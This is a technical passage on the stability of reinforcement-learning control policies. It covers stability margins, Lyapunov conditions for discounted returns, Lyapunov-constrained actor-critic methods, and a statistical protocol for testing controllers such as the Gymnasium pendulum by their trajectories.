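SAC's original walking exponent of 0.0661 gives α = 0.15 at γ = 0.99. Shrinking a change in the starting state from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ then only halves the bound on the difference in return. After GIFT, the exponent is 0.0047, which is below the threshold, so the return varies smoothly with the starting state.

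The formula for α gives the worst case, but the return surface is flat if the cost is constant, however chaotic the motion is. The worst case can also occur without chaos. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the state is multiplied by θ at every step but can't leave the range from −1 to 1, and the cost is the distance from zero. With θ = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, a run that starts at zero has a total cost of zero, while one that starts a millionth away has a total cost of about 26 out of a possible 100, because zero is an unstable equilibrium.

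Wang and colleagues tested the theory by changing a network's weights in tiny steps and plotting the cost. For a single pendulum, the curve was almost straight. For the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum, it became rougher as γ rose and had no visible slope at γ = 0.99. The one-legged hopper's curve was nearly straight at γ = 0.8 and jagged at 0.99. These networks had random weights, so the curves show how the cost behaves early in training, not near a trained policy.

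A higher γ, which earlier helped keep the optimal controller stable, therefore makes the return harder to optimise when the motion is chaotic. Learning algorithms still succeed on such tasks. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) attributes this to policies choosing random actions during training. The algorithm then works with an average over nearby actions, which smooths out the fine bumps.

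But the smoothing changes the problem. If the best policy has a very small region of attraction, it appears as a narrow spike in the return, and too much noise averages the spike away. With too little noise, the surface stays rough. Training failed at both extremes on a task in which the hopper has to stand. An evaluator who switches the noise off after training also measures a rougher return than the one the algorithm improved.

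### Stability margins

A controller can be stable in every test and still be close to instability. Engineers measure how close it is with stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. The gain can change, for example, because the motor is stronger than its specification. The delay margin is the amount of extra delay that can be added before the loop becomes unstable.

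In the doubling system, suppose the actuator delivers g times the commanded action. The undiscounted optimum u = −1.618x then gives

x(k+1) = (2 − 1.618g) x(k),

which is stable for g between 0.618 and 1.854. At γ = 0.5 the optimal loop is also stable, but only for g between 0.781 and 2.342. At γ = 1/3 the lower limit reaches 1, and a slightly weak actuator destabilises the loop. Discounting uses up the margin against weak actuators before it makes the loop itself unstable. An evaluator who measures the return only at g = 1 sees none of these limits.

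The upper gain margin of a continuous-time linear loop is the factor by which its gain can rise before an oscillation sustains itself. Engineers find it from the loop's response to sine waves. At some frequency, a wave that travels once round the loop returns delayed by half a cycle, so the correction reinforces the error. If that wave returns at a quarter of its original size, the margin is a factor of four. Engineers usually express the margin in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. A common minimum is 6 decibels, or a factor of about two.

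#### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Some optimal controllers have guaranteed margins. An LQR controller that observes the full state and acts continuously stays stable if its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half. But real controllers often have to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The optimal design for a linear system is then LQG (linear quadratic Gaussian) control, which feeds the best available estimate into an LQR controller. John Doyle showed in 1978 that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin.

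His example has two state variables, one action u and one measurement y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w and v are random noise, with intensities σ and 1. The running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². If the actuator delivers g times the commanded action, the optimal loop is unstable once g exceeds

1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

With q = σ = 1, the loop is stable only for g between about 0.92 and 1.056, so an actuator 6 per cent too strong destabilises it. With q = σ = 1,000, an actuator only 0.09 per cent too strong does so. In each case, no other controller has a lower expected cost on the exact model. Raising q and σ further can make the margin arbitrarily small.

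#### The gain margin of a neural network

The sine-wave formula assumes a linear loop, but a neural policy is nonlinear. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, describes how experienced engineers instead raise the gain of a nonlinear system by 6 decibels or more at each operating point and check whether the system remains stable.

The result of a stability test depends on the definition of instability used. Take the system x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with the policy u = −0.5 tanh(3x). Near zero the policy's slope is −1.5, so the multiplier is −0.5 and x settles to zero. If the gain rises by more than a third, or 2.5 decibels, zero becomes unstable. But tanh limits the action, so x stays bounded. At double the original gain, an increase of 6 decibels, x ends up alternating between about +0.43 and −0.43. A test for growing errors would pass this loop,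 while a test that requires x to settle would fail it.

#### Learned controllers against a classical one

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, measured margins for DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a learned model. They compared these with a classical controller, an LQR design with the accumulated error as an extra state variable. All five used the same quadratic cost. The simulated tasks were a chemical reactor that first responds in the wrong direction, two masses joined by a spring, and the steering of an underwater vehicle:

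| Task and controller | Squared tracking error | Gain margin | Delay margin (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor, classical | 2.0 | 40 | 1.70 |
| Reactor, learned | 1.0–1.2 | 1.83–2.51 | 0.70–1.61 |
| Two masses, classical | 6.04 | 21.15 | 0.17 |
| Two masses, learned | 7.13–8.56 | 1.43–2.85 | 0.25–0.52 |
| Vehicle, classical | 15.2 | 25.30 | 0.69 |
| Vehicle, learned | 1.7–7.4 | 13.32–16.45 | 0.32–0.42 |

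On the reactor, the learned controllers roughly halved the squared error but had far smaller gain margins. The paper defines the margin in decibels but reports the reactor figures without a unit. If they are in decibels, a gain increase of only 23 to 34 per cent would destabilise the learned controllers, and none would reach the usual 6 decibels. If they are plain factors, DDPG and TD3 exceed the equivalent factor of two, and PPO and TD-MPC2 fall just short.

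Agyei and colleagues give only the linear formula for the gain margin and do not explain how they applied it to the neural policies. They refer to Sarhadi for the detailed definitions, so they may have raised the gain step by step, but the threshold they used for instability is unknown. The exact margins are therefore uncertain, although the gap on the reactor is large in either unit.

The lower squared error on the reactor is also not the same as a higher return, because the shared cost includes control effort and the comparison doesn't report the total cost. The classical controller's total cost should be close to the minimum, because the reactor model is linear and the controller's designers had the exact model. The learned controllers probably balance error and effort differently.

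In the two-mass results, the learned controllers had larger errors and smaller gain margins than the classical one, so they did not simply trade margin for accuracy. They also used less than half the control effort and tolerated more delay. A single margin can't rank these controllers by robustness, because the classical one would fail first if the delay grew, while the learned ones would fail first if the gain grew.

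In a harder test, Agyei and colleagues limited how far and how fast the underwater vehicle's rudder could move, and added noise, a disturbance and dynamics missing from the model. The classical controller, which had the largest gain margin in the easier test, produced growing oscillations. All four learned controllers recovered, although their training had not included these conditions. The classical controller had no protection against windup, in which the accumulated error keeps growing while the actuator is at its limit.

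In Sarhadi's earlier comparison on the same kind of vehicle, a learned controller, DDPG, also had a large gain margin in the basic test. Its margin was 31.5, compared with 7.5 for model predictive control designed without actuator limits. A simple controller that responds to the error and its rate of change had a margin of 69.55, but it became unstable when Sarhadi added rudder limits, noise and unmodelled dynamics.

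## When a good return does imply stability, and what stability costs

A return does prove that a controller is stable under some conditions, such as when the task has no discount, runs never end, and the step cost is at least |x|², where |x| is the distance from the target. As in the detectability argument, a finite total cost J then forces the step costs to shrink to zero. The squared distance must also shrink to zero, because it is never larger than the step cost. The total cost also limits how long the system can stay away from the target, since a run can have at most J/r² steps at a distance of r or more. For example, a run with a total cost of 10 has at most 1,000 steps further than 0.1 from the target.

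### From convergence to stability

Convergence is not yet stability. With the motor that pushes only clockwise, every run ends upright at a finite cost, but a tiny clockwise lean costs almost a full turn. To exclude such cases, the cost must shrink to zero as the start approaches the target. Suppose that J(x) is at most a|x|² for some number a. Then J is a Lyapunov function:

1. J(x) is at least |x|², so it is positive away from the target, and it is zero at the target.
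2. The total cost from x is the cost of the first step plus the total cost from the next state, so J falls by the step cost at every step.
3. Because J never rises, |x(k)|² ≤ J(x(k)) ≤ J(x(0)) ≤ a|x(0)|². The distance never exceeds √a times its starting value.
4. Each step lowers J by at least |x|², which is at least J/a, so J loses at least the fraction 1/a of its value per step.

For the undiscounted optimum of the doubling system, a is 4.236, so J must fall by at least 24 per cent at each step, and it actually falls by 85 per cent.

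The argument does not require the controller to be optimal. The undiscounted LQR controller meets the argument's condition because its cost is no higher than that of any stabilising controller. The result also holds for cost functions that leave out some state variables, provided the system is detectable.

### A pass mark for discounted returns

With a discount, the cost from x is J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(x′), where ℓ(x) is the cost of the step and x′ is the next state. Rearranging gives

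J(x′) − J(x) = −[ℓ(x) − (1 − γ)J(x)] / γ.

J still falls wherever ℓ(x) is greater than (1 − γ)J(x). Since ℓ(x) is at least |x|², this holds at every nonzero starting state x if J(x) ≤ a|x|² for all x, with a constant a below 1/(1 − γ).

|x|²/(1 − γ) is the discounted cost of staying at the starting distance forever, ignoring the cost of the actions. A controller whose cost is below this threshold by a fixed percentage from every start is therefore stable. For the doubling system at γ = 0.9, the threshold is 10x². The policy u = −1.1x costs 8.15x² and passes, while the borderline policy u = −x costs 20x² and fails. At γ = 0.3 the threshold is 1.43x², about half the cost of the best controller, so no controller can pass.

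The same inequality explains why discounted optima are stable when γ is close enough to 1. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (De Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues, 2024) proves this for nonlinear systems, with an extra term for costs that don't penalise every state variable directly. A designer can find a safe γ without knowing the optimal controller, because the cost of any known policy is an upper bound on the optimal cost. In the doubling system, u = −2x has an undiscounted cost of 5x², so every optimum with γ above 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 must be stable, although the true threshold is 1/3.

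At γ = 0.99, a has to be below 100. This is harder at a higher control frequency, because the same motion takes more steps, which increases a.

### Value-function tests on a linear system

For linear systems with quadratic costs, de Brusse and colleagues compare several tests of this kind. Each uses the matrix P from the optimal value function xᵀPx. In the table, M < N means that N − M is positive definite. The last column refers to their two-variable system, which would settle on its own but which the optimal controller can destabilise.

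| Condition for stability | Range of γ, doubling system | Range of γ, two-variable system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1 − γ)P < Q | above 0.75 | no wider than the next row |
| (1 − γ)P < Q + KᵀRK | above 1/3 | 0.97 to 1 |
| (1 − γ)P < Q + γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP | above 1/3 | 0.30 to 1 |
| P with a correction term X | above 1/3 | below 0.02 and above 0.12 |

The condition (1 − γ)P < Q is the standing-still test in matrix form. Adding KᵀRK to the right-hand side also counts the cost of the actions. Both conditions require the value function to fall at every step, which is more than stability requires. In a stable loop, the step cost can rise before it falls, as can happen here when x₁ feeds into x₂, and the value function may then rise too. At γ = 0.9, the test with KᵀRK fails although the loop is stable.

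De Brusse and colleagues derive the condition with B differently. They suppose that the closed loop has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 or more and show that this contradicts the Riccati equation. On their example, the condition holds over a much wider range, but it still fails below 0.02 and between 0.12 and 0.30, even though the closed loop is stable there.

A linear loop passes the test with X exactly when it is stable. It passes if xᵀ(γP + X)x is a Lyapunov function for some X, which may be negative in some directions. Every stable linear loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function, so a suitable X exists whenever the loop is stable.

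The better tests also need more knowledge of the system. A designer can check (1 − γ)P < Q from the learned value function and the cost weights alone. The KᵀRK test also needs the policy, the third needs B, and the exact test needs the whole closed-loop matrix A + BK. Anyone who has that matrix can compute its eigenvalues, as de Brusse and colleagues point out. They intend the value-function tests for learning, where the designer may have an estimate of P but no reliable model.

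### Policy iteration from an unstable start

A learning algorithm usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so a guarantee that covers only the optimal controller has limited use. The 2024 paper extends the guarantee to policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's value function and choosing the best action according to that function.

As in discount annealing, the starting policy may be unstable as long as its discounted cost is finite. In the doubling system at γ = 0.8, u = −0.9x lets x grow by 10 per cent a step and has a discounted cost of 56.6x². Because this cost rises so steeply with x, the next policy, u = −1.957x, applies much stronger control and multiplies x by only 0.043 a step. The policy after that is u = −1.589x, which is close to the optimum of −1.529x.

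The paper's nonlinear example is a system with three state variables and two actions:

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + u₁(k)

x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) + u₂(k)

x₃(k+1) = x₃(k) + x₁(k)u₂(k) − x₂(k)u₁(k)

The starting policy, u₁ = x₁/15 and u₂ = −x₂, makes x₁ grow by 6.7 per cent a step. Its discounted cost is finite for γ below 0.88, and the stability condition requires γ above 0.77. At γ = 0.86, between these limits, the theory guarantees exponential stability after 20 iterations.

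Earlier error bounds for policy iteration contain the same factor 1/(1 − γ) as the bound for value iteration. The new bound avoids it by using the stability of the optimal loop. After i rounds, the error at x is at most γⁱ times the initial error at the state the optimal loop reaches from x in i steps. As i grows, that state approaches the target, where the initial error is zero. But each round requires the exact value function and the best action at every state.

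### Why reported returns rarely qualify

These proofs need the cost of an endless run from every starting state, but an evaluator only has the average cost of finite runs from a sample of those states. Every finite run without a numerical overflow has a finite cost, so a finite average does not show that the controller is stable.

Using a learned value function instead of measured runs introduces approximation error. Suppose there is no discount and V(x) = ℓ(x) + V(x′) holds to within ε at every state. Then V is guaranteed to fall only where the step cost exceeds ε. With ℓ = |x|² and ε = 0.01, V may not fall within 0.1 of the target, so the system might settle, drift or oscillate there. An error of 0.01 at every state gives a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴, but the error at some states can be much larger with the same mean squared error.

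*On stabilizing reinforcement learning without Lyapunov functions* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Malaniya, 2022) uses a fallback to guard against such errors. The learned controller acts as long as the critic's value falls by at least a minimum amount at each step. When it doesn't, a known stabilising policy takes over for that step, and the algorithm searches for new critic weights that restore the decrease. If the critic can represent a suitable Lyapunov function and the controller updates often enough, the state reaches a small ball around the target in bounded time. This guarantee requires the designer to already have a stabilising controller. An earlier method by Osinenko and colleagues started from a known Lyapunov function instead.

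### What a stable controller costs

A stable controller can have a much lower return than an unstable one. For the doubling system at γ = 0.3, the costs from x(0) are the following multiples of x(0)²:

| Policy | Multiplier per step | Discounted cost | Excess over the optimum | Undiscounted cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u = −0.920x | 1.080 | 2.840 | 0 | infinite |
| u = −1.01x | 0.99 | 2.861 | 0.7% | 101.5 |
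| u = −1.1x | 0.90 | 2.919 | 2.8% | 11.6 |
| u = −1.5x | 0.50 | 3.514 | 24% | 4.33 |
| u = −2x | 0 | 5 | 76% | 5 |

The policy u = −2x settles the state in one step but has the worst discounted score in the table. Without the discount, its cost is only 18 per cent above the optimum of 4.236. Requiring stability raises the discounted cost by less than 1 per cent here, and the rest of this policy's excess discounted cost comes from its faster convergence. But the stable policies with the lowest discounted cost are barely stable. Under u = −1.01x, the state takes 69 steps to halve, and it grows if the actuator is 1 per cent too weak.

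De Brusse and colleagues give two ways to design a stabilising replacement for the optimal controller of their two-variable system. Both involve solving a convex optimisation problem and require A and B to be known. One minimises an upper bound on the cost from a chosen starting state. From x₁ = x₂ = 1, the controllers it produces have costs up to 30 per cent above the optimum, depending on γ. At γ = 0.1 it produces u = −0.0081x₁ − 0.1409x₂, whose cost is about 10 per cent above that of the unstable optimal controller. After the first two steps, this replacement shrinks the state about eightfold per step.

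The other design searches for a stabilising gain as close as possible to the optimal one. Its excess cost is below 0.1 per cent for every γ, and de Brusse and colleagues found similar results from 16 other starting points. But a controller chosen for its closeness to an unstable one is likely to have a small stability margin, like u = −1.01x in the doubling system, and the cost comparison doesn't measure that margin.

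They also adapt policy iteration so that it never leaves the set of stabilising gains. It starts from a stabilising gain and moves only part of the way towards the gain that ordinary policy iteration would choose. They prove that there is always a move small enough to keep the gain stabilising, and that the cost never rises.

### Learning with guaranteed progress

Designers can also enforce a Lyapunov condition during learning. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) do this by restricting the actions. Their pendulum follows θ̈ = sin θ + u, with a torque of at most 0.225, so it has to swing back and forth to gather energy before it can reach upright. Its energy is

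E = 1 + cos θ + ½ω²,

and it needs E = 2 to coast up to the top. Energy changes at the rate ωu, so a torque in the direction of motion always raises it.

They gave one learning agent a choice between two controllers that push with the motion, at full or half torque, with a small correction near points where torque and gravity balance. Whichever it chooses, the energy rises by at least a fixed amount per one-second step, so the pendulum reaches E = 2 in bounded time even if the agent chooses at random. Other agents had fewer restrictions. Each version had 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials, with a test after each trial and a limit of 900 steps:

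| Actions available | Success in first ten tests | Mean time in last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy-raising only | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-raising and constant torques | 96% | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torques, with E = 2 as the goal | 82.4% | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torques and LQR, with upright as the goal | 50.4% | 18.7 s | timed out |

The agent with the guarantee ended up about 12 per cent slower than the least restricted agent. Near each turning point ω is close to zero, so pushing with the motion adds little energy. It is faster to brake, turn the pendulum round quickly and push again once it is moving, but the agent with the guarantee can't brake because that lowers the energy. It was still faster than the full-torque controller used alone, which took 24.83 seconds.

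A rare failure would hardly affect these averages. Each covers the last 1,000 tests of 25 runs, or 25,000 tests in total, so one 900-second timeout would add less than 0.04 seconds to the mean. Perkins and Barto do not report when the timeouts occurred, so they may all have occurred early in the runs.

Their guarantee covers reaching the goal, which is weaker than stability. If the pendulum later leans slightly and comes to rest, its energy is below 2, and the energy-raising controllers push it further over. It then has to swing round to get back up, so the upright position is not stable in Lyapunov's sense.

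### Learning the Lyapunov function

Perkins and Barto knew a suitable energy function in advance. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee*, learn a function L with a neural network while training the policy. Their algorithm, LAC (Lyapunov actor-critic), pushes the policy towards satisfying

average of [L(x′) − L(x) + αc(x)] ≤ 0

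over the sampled states, where c is the cost and α is a positive constant.

In a comparison using ten random seeds, LAC and SAC had similar total costs on a cart-pole, a cheetah, a robot arm and a swimmer. On two simulated gene networks, where the controller had to make a protein concentration follow a reference signal, SAC did not always find a working policy. In tests from 20 starts, LAC's runs converged to the reference, while SAC's diverged on one network and oscillated on the other.

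In another test, they discarded the SAC policies that had failed in training and changed the length of the cart's pole or the parameters of the gene network. The remaining SAC policies had performed well on the original systems but failed on all the altered ones, while LAC's policies kept working. This is direct evidence that controllers with good returns can differ greatly in robustness.

Over an endless run, the changes in a bounded L average out to zero, so the condition in the theorem behind LAC reduces to a long-run average cost of zero, whatever L is. The theorem therefore provides less than its name suggests. It is a variant of the argument that a finite undiscounted cost forces convergence, and it also needs endless runs.

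Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to remove that requirement. They state a probability of stability based on a finite number of runs of T steps each. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The average of L(x′) − L(x) + αc(x) over all the sampled steps is at most −ε.
- T is at least (B/ε)^(1/(1−p)), where B is larger than any value of L, and p, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles.

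These conditions cannot both be true. The changes in L along a run add up to L's final value minus its initial value, so the first condition requires L to fall by at least εT in an average run. L starts below B and cannot go below zero, so T must be less than B/ε. But the exponent 1/(1−p) is greater than 1, so the second condition requires T to be more than B/ε. With the settings in the paper, the second condition requires at least 150,000 steps, but the training runs had 250.

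In the experiment, the new algorithm, L-REINFORCE, brought a simulated cart and pole close to the target from several starts, while the standard algorithm, REINFORCE, left the cart off target and the pole oscillating. Han and colleagues give no returns for the two controllers. They warn that the cumulative cost cannot show whether a system is stable, because a stable system need not have the best return. They point out that REINFORCE is a special case of their method, in which L is the cost itself and α is 1.

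### Does the Lyapunov condition lower the return?

*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) provides a broader comparison. The paper introduces ALAC, which uses the discounted cost as L and demands a faster decrease as the policy improves. Some of its average costs, where lower is better, are:

| Task | SAC | LAC | ALAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 22.7 | 31.0 | 26.2 |
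| Half-cheetah | 16.6 | 119.5 | 1.7 |
| Ant | 155.2 | 166.9 | 101.0 |
| Humanoid | 441.9 | 431.3 | 354.6 |
| Minitaur (four-legged robot) | 692.2 | 612.2 | 493.0 |
| Reaching with a space robot | 8.9 | 35.2 | 1.6 |

LAC had a higher cost than SAC on six of the ten tasks, while ALAC had a lower cost than SAC on nine. A constraint cannot improve the best achievable return, so ALAC's advantage shows that SAC had stopped short of the optimum. The constraint can therefore help the search even when it excludes some good policies. The results also depend heavily on the version of the algorithm. One variant of LAC had a cost of 1.8 on the half-cheetah, compared with 119.5 for the version in the table.

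LAC and ALAC both need a cost that is zero at the target. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (Chang and Gao, 2021) presents POLYC, a method intended to give stability without this restriction. POLYC trains the Lyapunov function separately from the value function, so the reward can take any form.

Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to data stored from earlier policies. Their algorithm LSAC adds this penalty to SAC's objective:

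β max(0, rate of change of L + μ).

The penalty is zero when L falls at a rate of at least μ, and β weights it against the reward. On a pendulum task with ten seeds, LSAC reached the highest reward in the fewest steps. In a sample run, it also settled closer to upright than SAC or LAC. On a simulated drone, adding the same kind of penalty to PPO slightly raised the maximum reward and improved tracking accuracy. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee yet. A policy can still violate the condition if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

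### Putting stability into the reward

If stability matters, it seems natural to reward it. In the doubling system, a designer could pay a bonus whenever x² falls and charge the same amount when it rises, by subtracting c[x(k)² − x(k+1)²] from the cost of each step. For any policy with a finite cost, the discounted total of these terms changes the cost by

−cx(0)² + c[(1 − γ)/γ] × [γx(1)² + γ²x(2)² + …].

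The policy can't affect x(0), so the bonus acts exactly like a heavier weight on x². At γ = 0.3, it makes the optimal policy stable if c is above 1/7. If the actuator is half as strong, c must be above 1.86. The designer again needs to know the actuator's strength to choose c, as in the impossibility result of Perdomo and colleagues. If the bonus is instead c[x(k)² − γx(k+1)²], all the terms after x(0)² cancel, so the optimal policy is the same for every c.

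By contrast, a penalty on rises alone makes u = −x optimal at γ = 0.3 if it exceeds 1/7 per unit. That policy avoids the penalty by holding x at its starting value, so x neither grows nor settles. To make x settle, a penalty of this kind must require a minimum rate of decrease, as LSAC's μ does.

Kalman turned the problem round in 1964 and asked which stable feedback laws are optimal for some cost. For continuous-time linear systems with one actuator and an undiscounted quadratic cost, the answer is that the feedback must not amplify a disturbance at any frequency. Many stable controllers fail this condition. The doubling system has a similar restriction. With a step cost of wx² + u² and γ = 1, the Riccati equation gives

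w = P(P − 3) / (1 + P),

so P must exceed 3 for w to be positive. The multiplier 2/(1 + P) is then between 0 and 1/2, whereas a stable loop can have any multiplier between −1 and 1. No positive weight makes u = −1.1x optimal without a discount, although at γ = 0.3 a weight of 1.87 does.

If the cost can take any form, every controller is optimal for some cost. The step cost (u + 1.1x)² is zero under the stable policy u = −1.1x, which is therefore optimal at any γ. But the step cost (u + 0.92x)² makes u = −0.92x optimal in the same way, and that policy is unstable. To choose between the two costs, the designer has to know which gains stabilise the system.

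## Testing a controller by its trajectories

An evaluator can test stability directly, without using the cost function, by running the closed loop from many starting states and tracking where the state goes. The evaluator has to record the whole state at every step, because the motion may not show in the rewards alone, as happened with the chaotic Dreamer V3 controllers on the cart-pole tasks.

### Setting up the test

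The evaluator first freezes the policy by stopping learning, turning off exploration noise, and fixing any running averages used to rescale observations at their final values. If the policy has internal memory, the memory is part of the closed loop's state, so the evaluator also needs to state its starting value.

Next, the evaluator defines a target set and a tolerance. For a balancing task, these might be an angle within 3 degrees of upright and an angular velocity within 0.1 radians per second. For a walking robot, the target is a cycle of states. Defining both before the first run keeps the evaluator from choosing a tolerance because the controller meets it.

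A thorough test combines several ways of choosing the starting states. A grid maps the region of attraction, but it can miss a patch of failing starts smaller than its spacing. Random starts give an estimate of how often the controller fails. A search targets failures by taking the starts that were slowest to settle, shifting them slightly, keeping the shifts that delay settling further, and repeating. One failure from a search disproves the claim that every start settles, but it doesn't show how common failures are.

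Some test runs should start outside the training range, and others should start close to the target, on all sides of it. The theorem by Han and colleagues on judging stability from sampled runs similarly assumes that the starting distribution covers every state in some neighbourhood of the target, since otherwise the data may not show what happens there.

Each run should last several times as long as a training episode. The evaluator then repeats the test with one change at a time:

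- a sudden push after the system has settled
- noise in the sensor readings
- a delay between measurement and action
- different physical parameters, such as mass, friction or motor strength

The last part of each run decides its class:

| Class | Behaviour in the last part of the run |
| --- | --- |
| Converged | The state stays within the tolerance |
| Offset | The state hardly moves but lies outside the tolerance |
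| Cycling | The state keeps moving, with swings of constant size |
| Diverging | The swings grow, or the state leaves the target after reaching it |

Some runs fit none of these classes. If the swings are still shrinking, the run needs more time. If the motion is bounded but irregular, it may be chaotic, and the evaluator can estimate its Lyapunov exponent. Constant sensor noise prevents any run from coming exactly to rest, so the tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for it.

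### Reading a phase portrait

A phase portrait shows many runs as paths through state space. For a pendulum, the horizontal axis is usually the angle and the vertical axis the angular velocity. A positive velocity increases the angle, so paths move to the right in the upper half and to the left in the lower half. An equilibrium has zero velocity, so it lies on the horizontal axis.

Monga and Moehlis (2019), in *Supervised Learning Algorithms for Controlling Underactuated Dynamical Systems*, use an example that shows the main features. Without control, their system follows

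dx/dt = y

dy/dt = x − x³ − 0.1y.

The system behaves like a ball that rolls with slight friction over a hill between two valleys. The valleys are at x = −1 and x = 1, and the top of the hill is at x = 0.

Paths near a stable point spiral into it or converge on it along curves. Near (1, 0), the paths spiral inwards, and each turn is about 20 per cent smaller than the one before.

A boundary between regions of attraction appears where neighbouring paths separate. Exactly two paths run into the top of the hill, (0, 0), from opposite directions, and together they form the boundary. Paths leave the hilltop in two other directions. Two paths that start close together on either side of the boundary stay close until they near the hilltop, where one turns towards x = −1 and the other towards x = 1.

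A limit cycle appears as a closed curve. If the cycle is attracting, nearby trajectories spiral toward it from both inside and outside, so the evaluator needs to start runs on both sides. Without those runs, the cycle looks like one of the closed orbits of a frictionless pendulum.

Monga and Moehlis also study a nerve cell model with a stable resting state and an attracting cycle in which the cell fires every 14.91 milliseconds. An unstable cycle separates the two. Trajectories that start inside the unstable cycle lead to rest, and those that start outside it lead to steady firing. Forward simulation never settles on the unstable cycle, so the cycle appears on a map of outcomes only as the line where the outcome changes.

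Drift is the hardest feature to see. The path moves quickly until it is near the target, then slowly along the horizontal axis. This slow movement covers little of the plot, so drift can look like a stable point. Marking the path at equal time intervals makes the drift visible, as does a separate plot of the error against time.

For a pendulum whose policy depends only on angle and velocity, the paths should rarely cross, because the same state always leads to the same future. Frequent crossings mean the loop has state variables missing from the plot, such as an accumulated error, a memory or a delayed action.

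### A test for the torque-limited pendulum

Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning tasks, includes a pendulum that the controller must swing up and balance. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* documentation, the torque u is between −2 and 2, the angular velocity ω is between −8 and 8, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The reward for each step is −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²), as in the pendulum example at the start. An episode can start at any angle θ, but only with an angular velocity between −1 and 1.

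Seven eighths of the velocity range therefore contains no training starts. Training runs do enter it, because a pendulum that falls from upright reaches a velocity of about 7.7 at the bottom. But the policy may have little experience of some combinations of angle and velocity, such as passing through upright at a velocity of 6.

On this task, the return is a poor measure of how well a controller balances the pendulum. Rocking 3 degrees either way once a second lowers the return by only about 1.4 over a whole episode, while a single step spent hanging at the bottom lowers it by 9.9. A controller that never settles can therefore outscore one that settles perfectly but takes one step longer to swing up.

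A test could use these starts:

| Part of the test | Starting states | Number of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse grid | 72 angles, 5 degrees apart, and 65 velocities from −8 to 8 | 4,680 |
| Fine grid near upright | 21 angles from −5 to 5 degrees and 21 velocities from −0.5 to 0.5 | 441 |
| Random starts | uniform over all angles and velocities | 8,000 |
| Search | 100 shifts of each of the 50 slowest starts | 5,000 |

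Each run lasts 2,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 100 seconds in total, which is the length of ten training episodes. The evaluator has to override the library's 200-step limit and its default starting range. The whole test takes about 36 million simulated steps.

The last 500 steps determine a run's class. A run has converged if the angle stays within 3 degrees of upright and the velocity within 0.1. It is offset if the angle varies by less than half a degree but lies more than 3 degrees from upright. It is cycling if the largest swing in the last 250 steps is within 1 per cent of the largest swing in the 250 steps before. The simulator caps the velocity, so no run can go to infinity, and a runaway pendulum ends up spinning, rocking or hanging. A run therefore counts as diverging if its swings are still growing or if it settled upright and then left without returning.

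Where neighbouring grid points fall into different classes, the evaluator adds starts between them to trace the boundary. The motor is strong enough to bring the pendulum upright from anywhere in this range, given enough time, so a start that fails counts against the policy. The evaluator separately checks the start where the pendulum hangs at rest, because it stays there if the policy gives exactly zero torque.

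The size of the pushes also affects what the test measures. In the simulator, gravity accelerates the pendulum at 15 sin θ rad/s², where θ is the angle from upright, and the motor can add at most 6 rad/s². A pendulum at rest more than 23.6 degrees from upright therefore falls under any policy. An upright pendulum also falls if a push starts it moving faster than about 1.56 radians per second, even if the motor opposes the motion at full torque. Smaller pushes test whether the controller can keep the pendulum balanced, and larger ones test whether it can swing the pendulum back up.

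The evaluator can reuse the coarse grid for the remaining changes and so compare the maps point by point. Reasonable settings are a delay of one, two or three steps, a motor at 80 or 120 per cent of its nominal strength, and gravity 10 per cent weaker or stronger.

### How many runs are enough?

If a controller fails in a fraction p of random runs, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

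p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the true failure rate were higher than this, n clean runs would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. So n clean runs bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

| Clean runs | Bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a failure rate of 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% | 90% |
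| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.7% |
| 8,000 | 0.04% | below 10⁻¹⁷ |

An evaluator who did only twenty runs would probably have seen none of the failures in the peg-touching task, which occurred in fewer than 40 of 8,000 runs. An evaluator needs about 600 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 0.5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n after one failure in n runs, and about 6.3/n after two.

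Here n is the number of runs, not steps, because the steps within a run depend on each other. Grid points and search results don't count toward n either, because they aren't random samples.

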